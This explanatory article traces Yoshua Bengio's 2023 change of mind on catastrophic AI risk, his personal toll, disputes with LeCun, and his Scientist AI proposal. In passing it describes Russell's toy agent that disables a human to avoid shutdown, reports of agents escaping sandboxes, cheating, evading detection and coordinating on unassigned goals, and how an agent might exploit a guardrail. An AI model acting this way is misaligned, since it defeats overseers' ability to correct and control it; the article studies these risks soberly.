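# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 change of mind on catastrophic AI risk and its personal toll

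## What did Bengio believe about AI risk before 2023?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which networks with many layers of artificial neurons learn from examples. Until the winter of 2022–23, he thought that machines as capable as people were decades or centuries away and that his own research was good for humanity. Within a few months, he came to think that AI might cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and he moved his work from making AI more capable to making it safe. He has since written and spoken about how hard the change was for him and why he thinks many colleagues resist it.

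Bengio's research career began in 1986. He told Bright, in *Deep Learning*, that he took his doctorate in 1991, worked at MIT and Bell Labs, and joined the University of Montreal in 1993. In Montreal he founded Mila, now one of the largest academic centres for deep learning. Today's chatbots build on two pieces of his work, both of which he explained to Reese (2017) in *Voices in AI*. Around 2000 he developed neural language models that represent each word as a list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so what the network learns about cats also applies to dogs. Later his laboratory brought "attention" into machine translation. Earlier systems compressed a whole text into one internal summary and translated from that. A network with attention uses, at each step, the part of the original it needs for the next word. Attention led to the transformer, the design used in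 current large language models. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. At the time, Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Facebook, while Bengio stayed at his university.

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and a timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Bengio prefers that phrase to "existential risk" because people could lose control of an AI and suffer for it without dying out, as he told the journalist Garrison Lovely in an interview recorded in autumn 2023 (*Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, published by Obsolete). Catastrophic AI risk covers harm on the scale of a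 pandemic or a nuclear war, up to extinction, whether through loss of control or deliberate misuse. Knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both good and harmful ends, as nuclear physics can. Psychologists call fast intuition, such as recognising a face, system 1, and slow, deliberate reasoning, such as checking a proof, system 2. Bengio thought deep learning had become good at intuition but remained poor at reasoning, and he spent most of the decade before 2023 trying to add the reasoning.

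### A chain that hung on the timeline

Bengio gave his fullest account of his earlier view after he had abandoned it, in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He therefore expected society to gain large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought human-level AI would probably be quite different from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. In the meantime, he believed a few adjustments would keep AI development on track, such as regulation against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He thought it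 was good that some people studied AI safety, but he continued his own research on system 2, or deliberate reasoning.

Nearly all of these beliefs depend on how far off human-level AI is. If it might come in ten years, the benefits would not arrive long before the risks, and the machine may well be a larger version of one that researchers can already examine. Faith in regulation could still be reasonable on a shorter timeline, but only if the rules dealt with loss of control, which a ban on autonomous weapons does not.

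Bengio was vaguer about timelines in those years than the "decades to centuries" he later remembered. When Reese asked in 2017 whether people would eventually build an AGI, he answered "Certainly", but declined to say when. He compared research to climbing a mountain that hides the one behind it. He said existing ideas, with incremental work and enough computing power, might get there in perhaps ten years, or an unforeseen obstacle might delay the field for a hundred. A year later he told Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that guessing a date was useless and that he could say only that AGI would not arrive in the next few years. The short end of his 2017 range was therefore a decade, well below what he later remembered. His recollection has also varied somewhat. When Lovely described his old estimate to him as 20 to 100 years, he agreed with that too.

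Bengio's memory of thinking that machines were incompetent closely matches the record. In January 2016, Knight asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* about an AI that improves itself and becomes hard to control. Bengio replied that nobody built AI that way. He said a learning system gathers information slowly, from millions of examples, and gets better only at very specialised things. He added that the machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think artificial stupidity would be a better name for the field.

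He was just as dismissive with Ford in 2018. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned of a superintelligent AI in a loop of self-improvement, but Bengio said "I'm not concerned about these things". He called such scenarios science fiction, incompatible with how researchers then built AI, and thought they distracted from problems that governments could act on. Bengio could have revised these remarks before publication, because Ford sent each interviewee the edited transcript to revise. That October, he was milder on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that existential risk was very unlikely but deserved academic study, much as one might study what would happen if a meteorite destroyed the Earth.

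### The harms he did worry about

Bengio told Knight in 2016 that misuse worried him more than machines taking over, and gave as examples military uses, manipulation through clever advertising, and people losing their jobs. He helped start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI (2017–18), a statement of ethical principles that came out of talks with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities. He also worked on biases in data that can lead to discrimination. He signed an open letter on autonomous weapons and another to KAIST, a Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on them. He told Ford that KAIST had since promised to keep a human in the loop. In January 2019 he told the journal Nature that the dangers of abuse were "very real", according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019).

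This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 essay, in which Bengio accuses himself of having looked away from misuse as well as catastrophe. Read literally, the charge is too harsh, because he had talked about misuse to almost every interviewer for seven years. He had seen that AI was dual-use but had not applied this to his own research. He treated misuse as a problem for legislators, companies and armies, and hardly ever as a reason for a scientist to hold something back. The New York Times, in *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots'* (2019), quoted him on the use of algebra to aim missiles: "You can't blame the inventor of algebra for war." Consistent with this, he also admits in the essay that he had never thought to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous or whether some code should not be widely shared.

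### The arguments he had already heard

Bengio told Lovely that he first encountered the case for catastrophic AI risk about a decade before 2023, and that he had supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was very concerned about it and stayed at Mila for his doctorate. Bengio says he paid little attention to the idea.

The record suggests that Bengio gave AI risk some attention well before 2023. In January 2017 he attended a conference on beneficial AI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Afterwards he told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he had not thought about AI safety as much before, that the discussions had left a strong impression on him, and that he found Stuart Russell's technical proposals inspiring. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a capable machine pursuing an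 objective even slightly different from what people want could do them great harm. Bengio signed the principles that came out of the conference, with a reservation about the one on value alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human values. It called for designs that could "assure" alignment, a word he thought too strong because perfect alignment might be impossible.

In July, Open Philanthropy awarded a four-year, $2.4 million grant for technical research on risks from advanced AI, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators at the University of Montreal (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017). The funder reported "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own, although some of its technical advisers had reservations about his research plan. In an online discussion of the award, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*,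 one commenter recalled finding Bengio "pretty dismissive" three years before and credited the conference with changing his mind. Another said that Krueger ran safety meetings at Mila and had done a lot to interest Bengio in the subject. These forum comments deserve only modest weight, but they agree with what Bengio told Conn. He mentions neither the conference nor the grant in his 2023 essay.

Bengio mentions that he read and evaluated Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) before publication. He says he understood its argument about misalignment intellectually but did not take in what it meant for him and his career, and that he still believed AI research was, on balance, on a good path.

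### "Ridiculous"

In May 2026 Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reminded him that in 2019 he had called worries about loss of control "completely delusional and fantastical" in The New York Times. Bengio said he had not used those words. Wiblin corrected the quotation to "ridiculous" and suggested that it might have concerned only the Terminator scenario, after the films in which machines wage war on humanity. Bengio thought so. That scenario was ridiculous, he said, time travel and all, but his main reason for talking as he did was that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was very far off. (He now puts that down to wanting to feel good about his work.)

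The New York Times profile supports him on the main point, since it applied the word to the Terminator scenario, though the scenario it described did not involve time travel. It described a machine with human emotions that turns on its creator. Bengio objected that machines have no egos and that people who fear a revolt are projecting their own psychology onto them. His objection rules out loss of control through resentment or ambition, but it does not answer Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on machines having emotions.

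### The debate of autumn 2019

Six months later Bengio discussed Russell's argument with Russell in public. On 26 September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook and a long argument followed, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gain power, since both help it reach the goal.

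Russell made the point with a toy model. An agent earns reward only by fetching coffee, a human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the reward is 1, the chance of being switched off is *p*, and pressing the button carries no penalty, an agent that leaves the human alone can expect a reward of 1 − *p*, while one that presses the button can expect 1. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero. Zador objected to the assumption that pressing carries no penalty, because real humans retaliate and a robot that was not omnipotent would run a considerable risk by attacking them. LeCun thought that anyone clever enough to build such a machine would know better than to give it an objective without safeguards, and that a second machine built to neutralise the first would win.

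Bengio began as moderator, asking LeCun to answer Russell and then summarising both sides. He concluded that the debate depended on whether people could solve value misalignment. He wrote that it was not clear they could, though it seemed reasonable to think they would in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to run the remaining risk. He also asked how anyone could guarantee, even with a technical solution, that no single person would unleash dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power. Later in the thread, he found it hard to deny completely that future systems might outwit attempts to give them harmless objectives. He warned that as agents grow more powerful, their mistakes could threaten the whole of society and leave little time to react.

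These comments are difficult to reconcile with parts of his later account. He told Lovely that even five years earlier, which would be 2018, he might have answered the problem with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". But he had doubted in print in 2017 that this was possible, and he doubted it again here. The belief that one cannot do much about the safety of unknown systems also sounds more like LeCun's in this exchange. LeCun wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted the line on 10 October. Bengio agreed with him about the unknowns but concluded that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

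Yet later that month he told BBC News, in *Why Terminator*, that super-intelligent AI was very far away, that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence, and that people should worry instead about human abuse of AI. He was probably speaking differently in part because of the audience. He had told Fridman the year before that researchers should have one kind of discussion among themselves and that the public needed another, about weapons, surveillance, jobs and discrimination. If he kept to that rule, his press interviews understate his concern. The two positions are also compatible. In the debate he had conceded a good deal to Russell, but he still held that researchers had tools that might lead to a solution and that the machines in question were "not for tomorrow".

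## Why did ChatGPT change his mind when earlier arguments had not?

Bengio had largely accepted Russell's argument about misaligned machines in principle, but he thought such a machine was far away. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next few months, ChatGPT led him to believe that such a machine might be close, although he learned nothing new from it about misaligned goals.

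In his August 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some. In unusual cases it produced incoherent text, which suggested that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, however, he was more and more impressed. He decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He had not expected that. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but it could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning".

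OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress on system 2, or deliberate reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and used more computing power, longer training, or more and better data. This was awkward for him, because he had argued in his papers that deep learning lacked some ingredients for such reasoning. He had also been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the remaining gap. If scale had closed part of the gap and a method like his could close the rest, human-level AI might be only years away.

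Two of these steps are weaker than the others. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design, so Bengio was guessing about it, and researchers are often too hopeful about their own methods. Progress on reasoning did continue, but through a different method. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

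In 2017, Bengio had compared research to climbing a mountain that hides the next one, which was a good objection to his later concern. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, is a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried, and the sceptic makes the mountain comparison. Bengio replied "Very true", but said his concern did not depend on scaling being enough. There might or might not be another mountain, companies were now spending billions of dollars to get ahead, and researchers had failed to foresee the recent progress, so he thought "agnostic prudence" was wiser.

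### A window from 2028 to 2043

Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, which means between 2028 and 2043, counting from August 2023.

The estimate is rougher than it looks. In the June FAQ he gave the same 5 to 20 years as a 95% interval for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and put his old estimate at 20 to 100 years. In September 2023 TIME reported 5 to 20 years for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. The same range was therefore given for three different milestones within one summer. He may have expected them to follow one another quickly, but more likely the range was a broad judgement that he did not adjust to each wording. TIME added that Hinton had also arrived at 5 to 20 years, and Bengio told the magazine that the two had reached similar conclusions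 without talking to each other. Their agreement gives the estimate some support, though both were reacting to the same few systems.

The window has not yet opened, but there is now much better evidence about the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and the update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reported. If the four-month pace held until August 2028, when the window opens, models could complete tasks about 38 times as long as in November 2026. *Robustness check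 of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The steady gains are on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but human-level AI would need much more. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at this kind of work too. METR places newer models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year ago.

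Progress may also be speeding up. METR studied the AI company Anthropic and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Bengio's old estimate now looks far too long. His new one has held up well, and if judgement improves as coding has, the early part of the window is more likely than the late part.

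### Why AI might not stop at human level

Bengio also changed his mind about what would happen once machines matched people. He adopted Hinton's argument, made in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence will automatically be superhuman because it runs on digital hardware. Computers calculate exactly, and they can share what they learn. A thousand copies of one network can each study different material and then combine the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, so that every copy benefits from all of the material. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into words, and Bengio estimates that spoken language carries about 39 bits a second.

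A fairly small language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits. At 39 bits a second, a person would need about 91 years of nonstop talking to say them all. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second sends them in 1.1 seconds.

But this calculation compares how fast the two channels carry data, not how fast they carry knowledge. A physicist can pass on a discovery in a sentence because the listener already knows the background, while a network may need many weights to store it. Fast sharing does not by itself produce an idea that none of the copies had, or shorten a months-long laboratory experiment. Hinton's argument is a good reason to expect that a machine with human-level abilities would know far more than any person and learn faster from large amounts of data, but a weaker reason to expect better judgement or deeper insight.

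This argument does not by itself explain why Bengio changed his mind when he did, since computers were already digital in 2019. It mattered to him once he thought that human-level AI, the argument's starting point, might be near.

### The second conclusion

As he grew more worried, Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", a point he called critically important. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. In the FAQ he was quite confident that people could build a safe superhuman AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own. But someone could easily write a program that queried it about how to reach a goal and then acted on the answers. A program called Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT.

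This conclusion is separate from the shorter timeline, and his alarm about loss of control depends on both. If engineers knew how to control agents, the task would be to make sure that everyone used the known methods, even with human-level AI ten years away. If nobody knows how but capable agents are a century away, researchers have time to find out, which is roughly what Bengio used to think. The shorter timeline was the newer idea for him, since he had already doubted in 2017 and 2019 that people could align a machine's goals perfectly.

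Even an AI that does exactly what it is told is dangerous when someone wants to misuse it. Bengio realised that large language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about people and society, which bad actors might one day exploit against democracy, public safety and national security. With the right instructions or a little extra training, a user could use an apparently harmless system for malicious purposes, at almost no cost and with less technical skill than before.

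In the FAQ he combined these concerns in a formula and asked experts to supply their own numbers. *A* is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. If they do, *B* is the probability that someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal, and *C* that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the probability that existing defences then prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk is approximately

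*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are each 50% and *D* is 80%. The risk is then 7.5%. Lowering only *A* to 1%, closer to Bengio's earlier view, reduces the risk to 0.15%. Solving the control problem instead, so that *C* is zero, reduces it only to 5%, because misuse remains. The formula is crude because it treats *B* and *C* as independent, although people careless about one would probably be careless about the other, and because it assumes that defences work equally well against both. Still, it shows how much of the change in Bengio's view could come from the timeline alone.

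### Going public

Bengio took his first public step in March 2023, before he had worked all of this out. He was the first to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Pringle (2023) in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed it. That week Bengio also called for governments to register and audit companies that build powerful AI, and for people who work closely with such systems to have certification and ethical training. He published the FAQ in June, testified before the US Senate in July and published his essay in August.

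### LeCun's objections

LeCun opposed the pause. He favoured regulating products but thought that regulating research and development would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer, Pringle reported. He still held, as he had argued in 2019, that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he compared some misuse scenarios to James Bond villains' plots and said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems".

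Bengio and LeCun agreed about current systems. Bengio wrote in the FAQ that existing AI was not yet competent enough to cause such havoc, but asked about AI 5 or 10 years later. The FAQ does not name LeCun, but several of its answers address his arguments. Bengio answered the argument about the drive to dominate with instrumental convergence, and added that people have driven many species to extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things. This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on AI having a drive to dominate.

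Bengio also argued for regulating research as well as products. He worried most about a new algorithm that, once someone scaled it up, produced a sudden jump in intelligence. Whoever ran that first system would have "something like dynamite in their hands" before there was any product to regulate. He said he used to share the objection that nobody could have written aeroplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. But ChatGPT had over 100 million users, so AI was well past that stage, and people had proposed controls on atomic power as early as the 1910s. He also challenged the idea that people will simply not build a machine if it is unsafe, pointing to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

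LeCun's timeline is now at least as short as Bengio's. In 2025 he said that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, though probably not through today's language models (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*). That would be between 2030 and 2035, well inside Bengio's window. But LeCun expects such systems to have objectives and guardrails that make them safe by design. In 2024 Bengio said that they both accepted the possibility of an existential risk but disagreed about when it might come and whether industry could contain it (Owen, *AI's existential risks*).

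LeCun's most recent statements leave less room for that possibility. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). At an event in Seoul that month, he called an AI takeover science fiction (Park [박], 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many fields, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He does see some danger in today's designs, and said in April that it "might be dangerous" for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences (Brown University, 2026).

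By then the argument about control had turned to real incidents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio discussed recent cases in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. He treated these as a misalignment problem as well as a security one, and told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (in BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*). LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. A leaky sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it tried to, which is what Bengio was asking. The incidents therefore support his second conclusion, at least for current agents, though they do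 not show that the problem is unsolvable. Bengio told Wiblin in May 2026 that nobody, including him, could guarantee that the companies' present methods would fail.

### Reason and love

In 2023 Bengio presented his change of mind mainly as a response to evidence, though one that was painful to accept. In 2026 he gave emotion a much larger role. He told Wiblin that for most people, reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes them in the wrong direction, and that they need another emotion to counter it, an idea he credited to Buddhists. In his case, love for his children countered the wish to feel good about his work. He said that after ChatGPT he could not have lived with himself if he had done nothing.

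Bengio also mentioned his grandchild, who was one year old in early 2023. Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (2026), described the change as more an emotional realization than an intellectual one. Bengio told them he had thought about the child at age 21: "Will he have a life? Will he live in a democracy?"

The accounts also differ slightly on his first reaction. TIME wrote that he had a "visceral" reaction upon encountering ChatGPT, whereas he wrote in his essay that he began by looking for its mistakes. Both accounts date from August and September 2023, so neither relies on a fresher memory. The essay is the better guide to the order of events because it is more detailed and in his own words, while TIME quoted a single word. He may well have felt the shock a few weeks later, when he stopped finding the mistakes reassuring. In both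 accounts, the whole adjustment took him the winter and much of the spring.

Love cannot explain the timing on its own, because Bengio already had children in 2019, when he read Russell's book and carried on with his research. It became a reason to act when the new timeline meant that the danger could reach people he knows, rather than only people living centuries from now. His grandchild will turn 21 just before the window closes in 2043.

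Evidence explains the change of belief better than love does, partly because Bengio did not want to believe in the risk. He told Wiblin that for a while he hoped somebody could reassure him, and that he talked to people who thought all would be well. In the FAQ, written at the time, he said that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Love may explain why he acted on the new belief instead of putting it aside, as he had done with Russell's argument. The only evidence for this is his own account, and its emphasis has changed over time. In the 2023 essay, his grandchild appears after the evidence and the conclusions, as a reason why he could not ignore them. By 2026, he was describing love for his family as the reason he changed his mind.

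## Did he say he felt "lost", and what toll has he described?

On 31 May 2023, the week Bengio signed the statement on extinction, the BBC published an interview with him headlined "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Pringle covered the interview in Fortune the same day, quoting him as telling the BBC that it was emotionally challenging for people inside the field and that "You could say I feel lost." He added that one had to keep going, discuss the problem and encourage others to think about it too.

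Bengio began his August essay by calling the headline "a statement I never made", to the BBC or any other media. In his account, which does not include the word "lost", he had said that it was emotionally challenging for people on the inside, especially for someone like him who had built a career and an identity around "bringing something useful and good to society".

The two quotations begin with the same ten words. In Pringle's version, these are followed by "he said" and then "You could say I feel lost". Bengio's version instead continues with the clause about career and identity and ends there. That clause would fit where Pringle's version has "he said", so both quotations may come from one longer answer.

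Bengio may be denying that he ever told the BBC he felt lost, in which case the quotation in Fortune is wrong. His phrase "What I actually said" supports this reading, because he offers his own quotation as a replacement. Or he may be denying only that he felt lost over his life's work, which is the BBC's wording and not part of the quotation in Fortune. He would then have accepted "lost" as a loose word for a hard few months, and objected when the BBC applied it to a career of nearly four decades. This second reading is somewhat more likely, because it allows both quotations to be genuine. "You could say I feel lost" is also followed directly by a remark about keeping going, which a journalist is unlikely to have made up. But Fortune was relaying the BBC's interview, so its article is not independent confirmation, and the recording would be needed to settle the matter.

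Fortune's headline had Bengio expressing regrets over his life's work. In the article, he comes closest to that in a comparison with climate change, saying it would be better if people had not put so much carbon into the atmosphere, but it is "never too late to improve". He has been plainer about regretting his lack of foresight. In the essay he called himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring that science is dual-use. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that he should have seen earlier that researchers were building something extremely powerful that "we don't know how to control", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *We’re Building Systems That We Don’t Know How to Control* (2026).

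### The toll in his own words

Bengio explained in the essay that he had found it so challenging to change his mind about whether his work, on its current course, was aligned with his values. He meant his work in the race to close the gap between the best AI and human intelligence, which had occupied him for most of a decade. He still described his earlier research as "a pure pursuit of knowledge, beautiful", if mostly detached from society. This also counts against the BBC's headline, since he doubted where the work was heading rather than everything he had done.

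Later that August, he told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". He compared it to believing that you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". The comparison is better evidence of how the discovery felt than of what he expected to happen, because in the same interview he said only that AI might be catastrophic and talked about how to lower the odds. He did, however, say that the situation "looks desperate for humanity".

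In the essay, Bengio wrote that it was "truly horrible" even to entertain these thoughts. Some days he wished he could brush them away, or go back to before 2023, when they did not occupy his conscious mind as much.

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that changing his mind "wasn't easy" because he had been a huge proponent of AI's benefits and had thought that scientific advances should always be positive. He said that "love, not fear" made him change course, though a year later he told Wiblin that at first he had been extremely concerned and anxious about the future of his children and grandchild.

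### Relief

Bengio told Wiblin that deciding to do something about the problem was "what saved me from all that anxiety". He finds that working on a question, such as how to build a safe system or why people do not take the risks seriously, lifts much of the burden of thinking about what could go wrong, even with no guarantee that the work will succeed. People often ask him whether he is optimistic or pessimistic, and he answers that it doesn't matter, because each person can only try to "shift the needle even a little bit". He had similarly told TIME in 2023 that he could not bring the risks to zero, but that if people could make a bad outcome ten times less likely, "well, let's do it."

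The relief probably came more slowly than he suggests in his summary. In August 2023, after five months of speaking out, he still had days when he wanted the thoughts to go away.

In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He told her that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". That description fits the first weeks of 2023, but by June he was already quite confident that people could build a safe AI that only answered questions. He did not yet have a reply to his own objection that anyone could turn such a system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal.

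### Scientist AI and the doubts about it

Bengio now thinks he has a reply, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop it, launched in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people reward. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using text that its developers have labelled either as something somebody said or as an established fact, such as a checked proof. Bengio argues that it would have no goals of its own, because its developers would train it only to explain past data and would never reward it for what happens after it answers.

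The Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability of harm from each action an ordinary AI agent proposed, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high. Later, LawZero would turn the same system into an agent by asking it which actions were likely to achieve the user's goal safely. Bengio worried about this conversion in 2023, but the question about harm is now built in. He told Wiblin that he could show mathematically that such a system would have only a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult, harmful goal of its own accord. An untrained network isn't competent enough to carry out a harmful plan, and the training he proposes pushes it away from learning how. The guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch, and it does not cover people who misuse the system or remove the guardrail.

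*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system cannot work out causes from correlations alone. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, something else may cause both, or the sample may be skewed. To find out which, an AI has to act or start with causal assumptions. Reinforcement learning lets it act, but Bengio considers that method too dangerous. He replies that a Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. This answers much of the objection, since a model can learn from an experiment's results without having run it, but it doesn't help with questions nobody has tested. For those, Bengio would build an agent on top of the predictor to choose informative experiments, with a guardrail to rule out harmful ones, so the system's safety would again depend on the guardrail.

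According to the same critique, probably no one can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The version Bengio described to Wiblin mostly avoids this problem, because it uses statements in ordinary language and needs no mathematical definition of harm. If a statement is ambiguous, the system should give a probability well away from 0 and 1, and the guardrail will probably refuse the request. It could therefore refuse too many requests. Most of the system's established facts would come from mathematics, computer programs and science, but judging harm takes knowledge of people and societies, which it would have to learn almost entirely from people's claims. When Wiblin asked whether it might answer "I don't know" all the time, Bengio said he would prefer that to the overconfidence of current models. That preference is sensible for a safety device, but companies may not keep a guardrail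 that blocks a lot of ordinary work.

Wiblin noted in his summary of the interview that critics also worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. This is the more serious doubt, because the version LawZero can build soonest is also the weakest. Bengio concedes that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Training the two together would prevent this, but he thinks that version might take "more years than months". In his 2025 talk, Bengio cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Even at that pace, in two years the best models would complete tasks about 11 times as long as they do now.

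Money is a constraint too. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026. In September, Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio expects sums of that size to pay for a proof of concept, but a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. In April, his team was still planning to train small models from scratch, and retrain larger existing ones, to see whether they became more honest without becoming less capable. He admitted to Goldman that his confidence is uncommon among people who work on catastrophic AI risk.

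### The warnings of autumn 2026

In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published on 9 September, Bengio (2026) wrote that recent cybersecurity incidents had given people a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The most alarming had happened in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform. Six days after the article appeared, he told the news agency AFP that such autonomous action was the central threat. He feared that agents would be able to get into any company, and might learn to form bonds with individuals and persuade them to act against the common interest. He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme", but said even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He wanted countries to govern AI through treaties and institutions, as they do nuclear weapons.

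As with the BBC interview, the Korea Times headline on the AFP story, "We're losing control", was blunter than the quotation under it. In the full sentence, Bengio said there was a reason that companies were saying so. He evidently agreed with them, but in his own article he used the word "preview", which implies that the worst has not happened yet. On 24 November he was blunt himself, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

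These warnings do not mean that he had lost the hope he expressed in January, because he was alarmed then too. Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026) reported that in early 2026 he said AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at a machine-learning conference that year, Bengio presented the control problem as unsolved and Scientist AI as a safer path.

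He can hold both views because he is confident about what researchers could build but alarmed by what companies are building. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Scientist AI works and, if it does, a 20% chance that the leading companies adopt it in time. The chance that it prevents a loss of control is then at most 18%. Bengio thinks the companies take excessive risks because any one of them that put safety first would fall behind. While racing, they also have little attention to spare for a different way of training models, even if they have the money. He hopes a working demonstration would change this, since governments could more easily demand safety if they knew a safe and competitive system was possible.

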